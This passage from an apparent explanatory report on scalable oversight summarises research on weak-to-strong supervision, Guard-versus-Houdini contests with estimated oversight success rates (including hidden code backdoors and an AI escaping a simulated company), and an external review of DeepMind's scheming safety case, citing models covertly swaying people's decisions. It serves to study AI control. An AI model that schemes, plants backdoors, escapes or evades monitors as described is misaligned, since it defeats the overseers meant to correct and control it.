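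The researchers used the weak model to teach a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, and so on up to the largest. In chess, these smaller steps improved the PGR, especially for large students. They helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) later described the same pattern for the same three kinds of task, but its description is so similar that it may not be independent evidence.

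### How oversight changes with the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer, the Guard, and a stronger system, the Houdini. Unlike Burns's student models, which were not trying to mislead their teachers, the Houdini tries to defeat the Guard. Each has an Elo rating specific to the contest, and the gap between the ratings predicts the Guard's chance of winning, as in chess.

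Skill in the contest depends on general ability, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. In their model, the contest rating stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum g₁, then rises in a straight line, and stops rising at g₂, where extra ability no longer helps:

contest rating = base + α × (general rating − g₁), between g₁ and g₂.

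The slope α measures how much performance in the contest improves with each point of general ability. Guards and Houdinis have separate lines, so the same gap in general ability can mean a large disadvantage in one contest and none in another.

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games between language models. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's:

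| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would win half the debates, so the Debate figure is hardly a success. The other rates are close to 9%, which would be the Guard's chance of winning if a 400-point gap in general ability produced an equal gap in the contest. The researchers expect the rates to fall further as the gap grows.

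These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each overseen system then oversees the next. More steps aren't always better, because every one has to succeed. If equally able Guards and Houdinis have equal contest ratings, bridging a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. But if the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58%. Splitting the gap therefore helps when the task favours the overseer.

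The percentages come from fitted lines, not from direct tests of such a chain. The researchers also told the Houdinis to act as adversaries, and an escape in a role-play is much easier than a real one. The backdoors were simple, and more capable Houdinis did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often, not because working ones were harder to spot.

The figures have little bearing on a language model directing Stockfish, because Stockfish isn't trying to beat its controller. They are more relevant when a strong general model directs the optimizer and a weaker model oversees both. The slopes may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate, extra ability helped the judge but not the debater, whereas in Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more than the defender. Oversight has a better chance of keeping up in tasks like Debate.

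### Checkers that never tire

An AI controller has some clear advantages over a person. It doesn't get tired or bored, so it can apply the same check to the ten-thousandth answer as to the first. It can try a calculation in several ways, run a second engine or test a tool on known answers for far less money than Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers. It can also submit its work to a proof checker or an automatic evaluator after each change.

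Extra checks by the same model may add little. Copies of a model give slightly different answers from one run to the next, but they have the same training and so probably share many blind spots.

The problem is worse if the reviewer is also similar to the system under review. *Hallucinations on the Board* points out that a language model judging another's chess commentary has the same weaknesses in chess as the model it judges. One such judge gave near-perfect scores for relevance and completeness to commentary from models that often explained moves badly. The paper proposes splitting the commentary into single claims and checking them with chess tools, which provide information the judge lacks.

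People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match a language model's. People also know what they want. A person who directs an engine through a language model has to explain the goal to the model, which then has to express it to the engine, and part of the goal can be lost at either step.

### Work that reviewers can't follow

A 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case raised the question of what happens when the people at the end of the chain can't understand the work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind used its safety case to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want. One premise was that ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight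 would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, argue that oversight of employees is a poor guide to overseeing AI, partly because an AI may have narrow superhuman skills that make its work harder for reviewers to understand. DeepMind had itself raised this objection, noting that a model with coding or cybersecurity skills beyond human comprehension might do harm without much stealth. Barrett and colleagues say the safety case left the objection unanswered.

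They also note that an AI can act faster than people and produce more than they can review, and that many copies of it can fail in the same way. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

The reviewers' point about superhuman skills is an argument rather than a finding, because they did not measure how much reviewers understand. In one of their historical examples, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The failure involved no stealth or superhuman skill, so it is good evidence against the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. It doesn't show how much worse oversight becomes when the work is beyond the reviewer. Chess gives some support for the claim that oversight does get worse, since even world champions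 could predict only about half of AlphaZero's moves in the test positions after studying similar ones.

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage of human attention, but Barrett and colleagues warn that oversight becomes circular when AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logs later used to oversee AI. A flaw in the first system could then weaken the checks on its successors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform under realistic attack, and evidence that the layers of oversight are independent.
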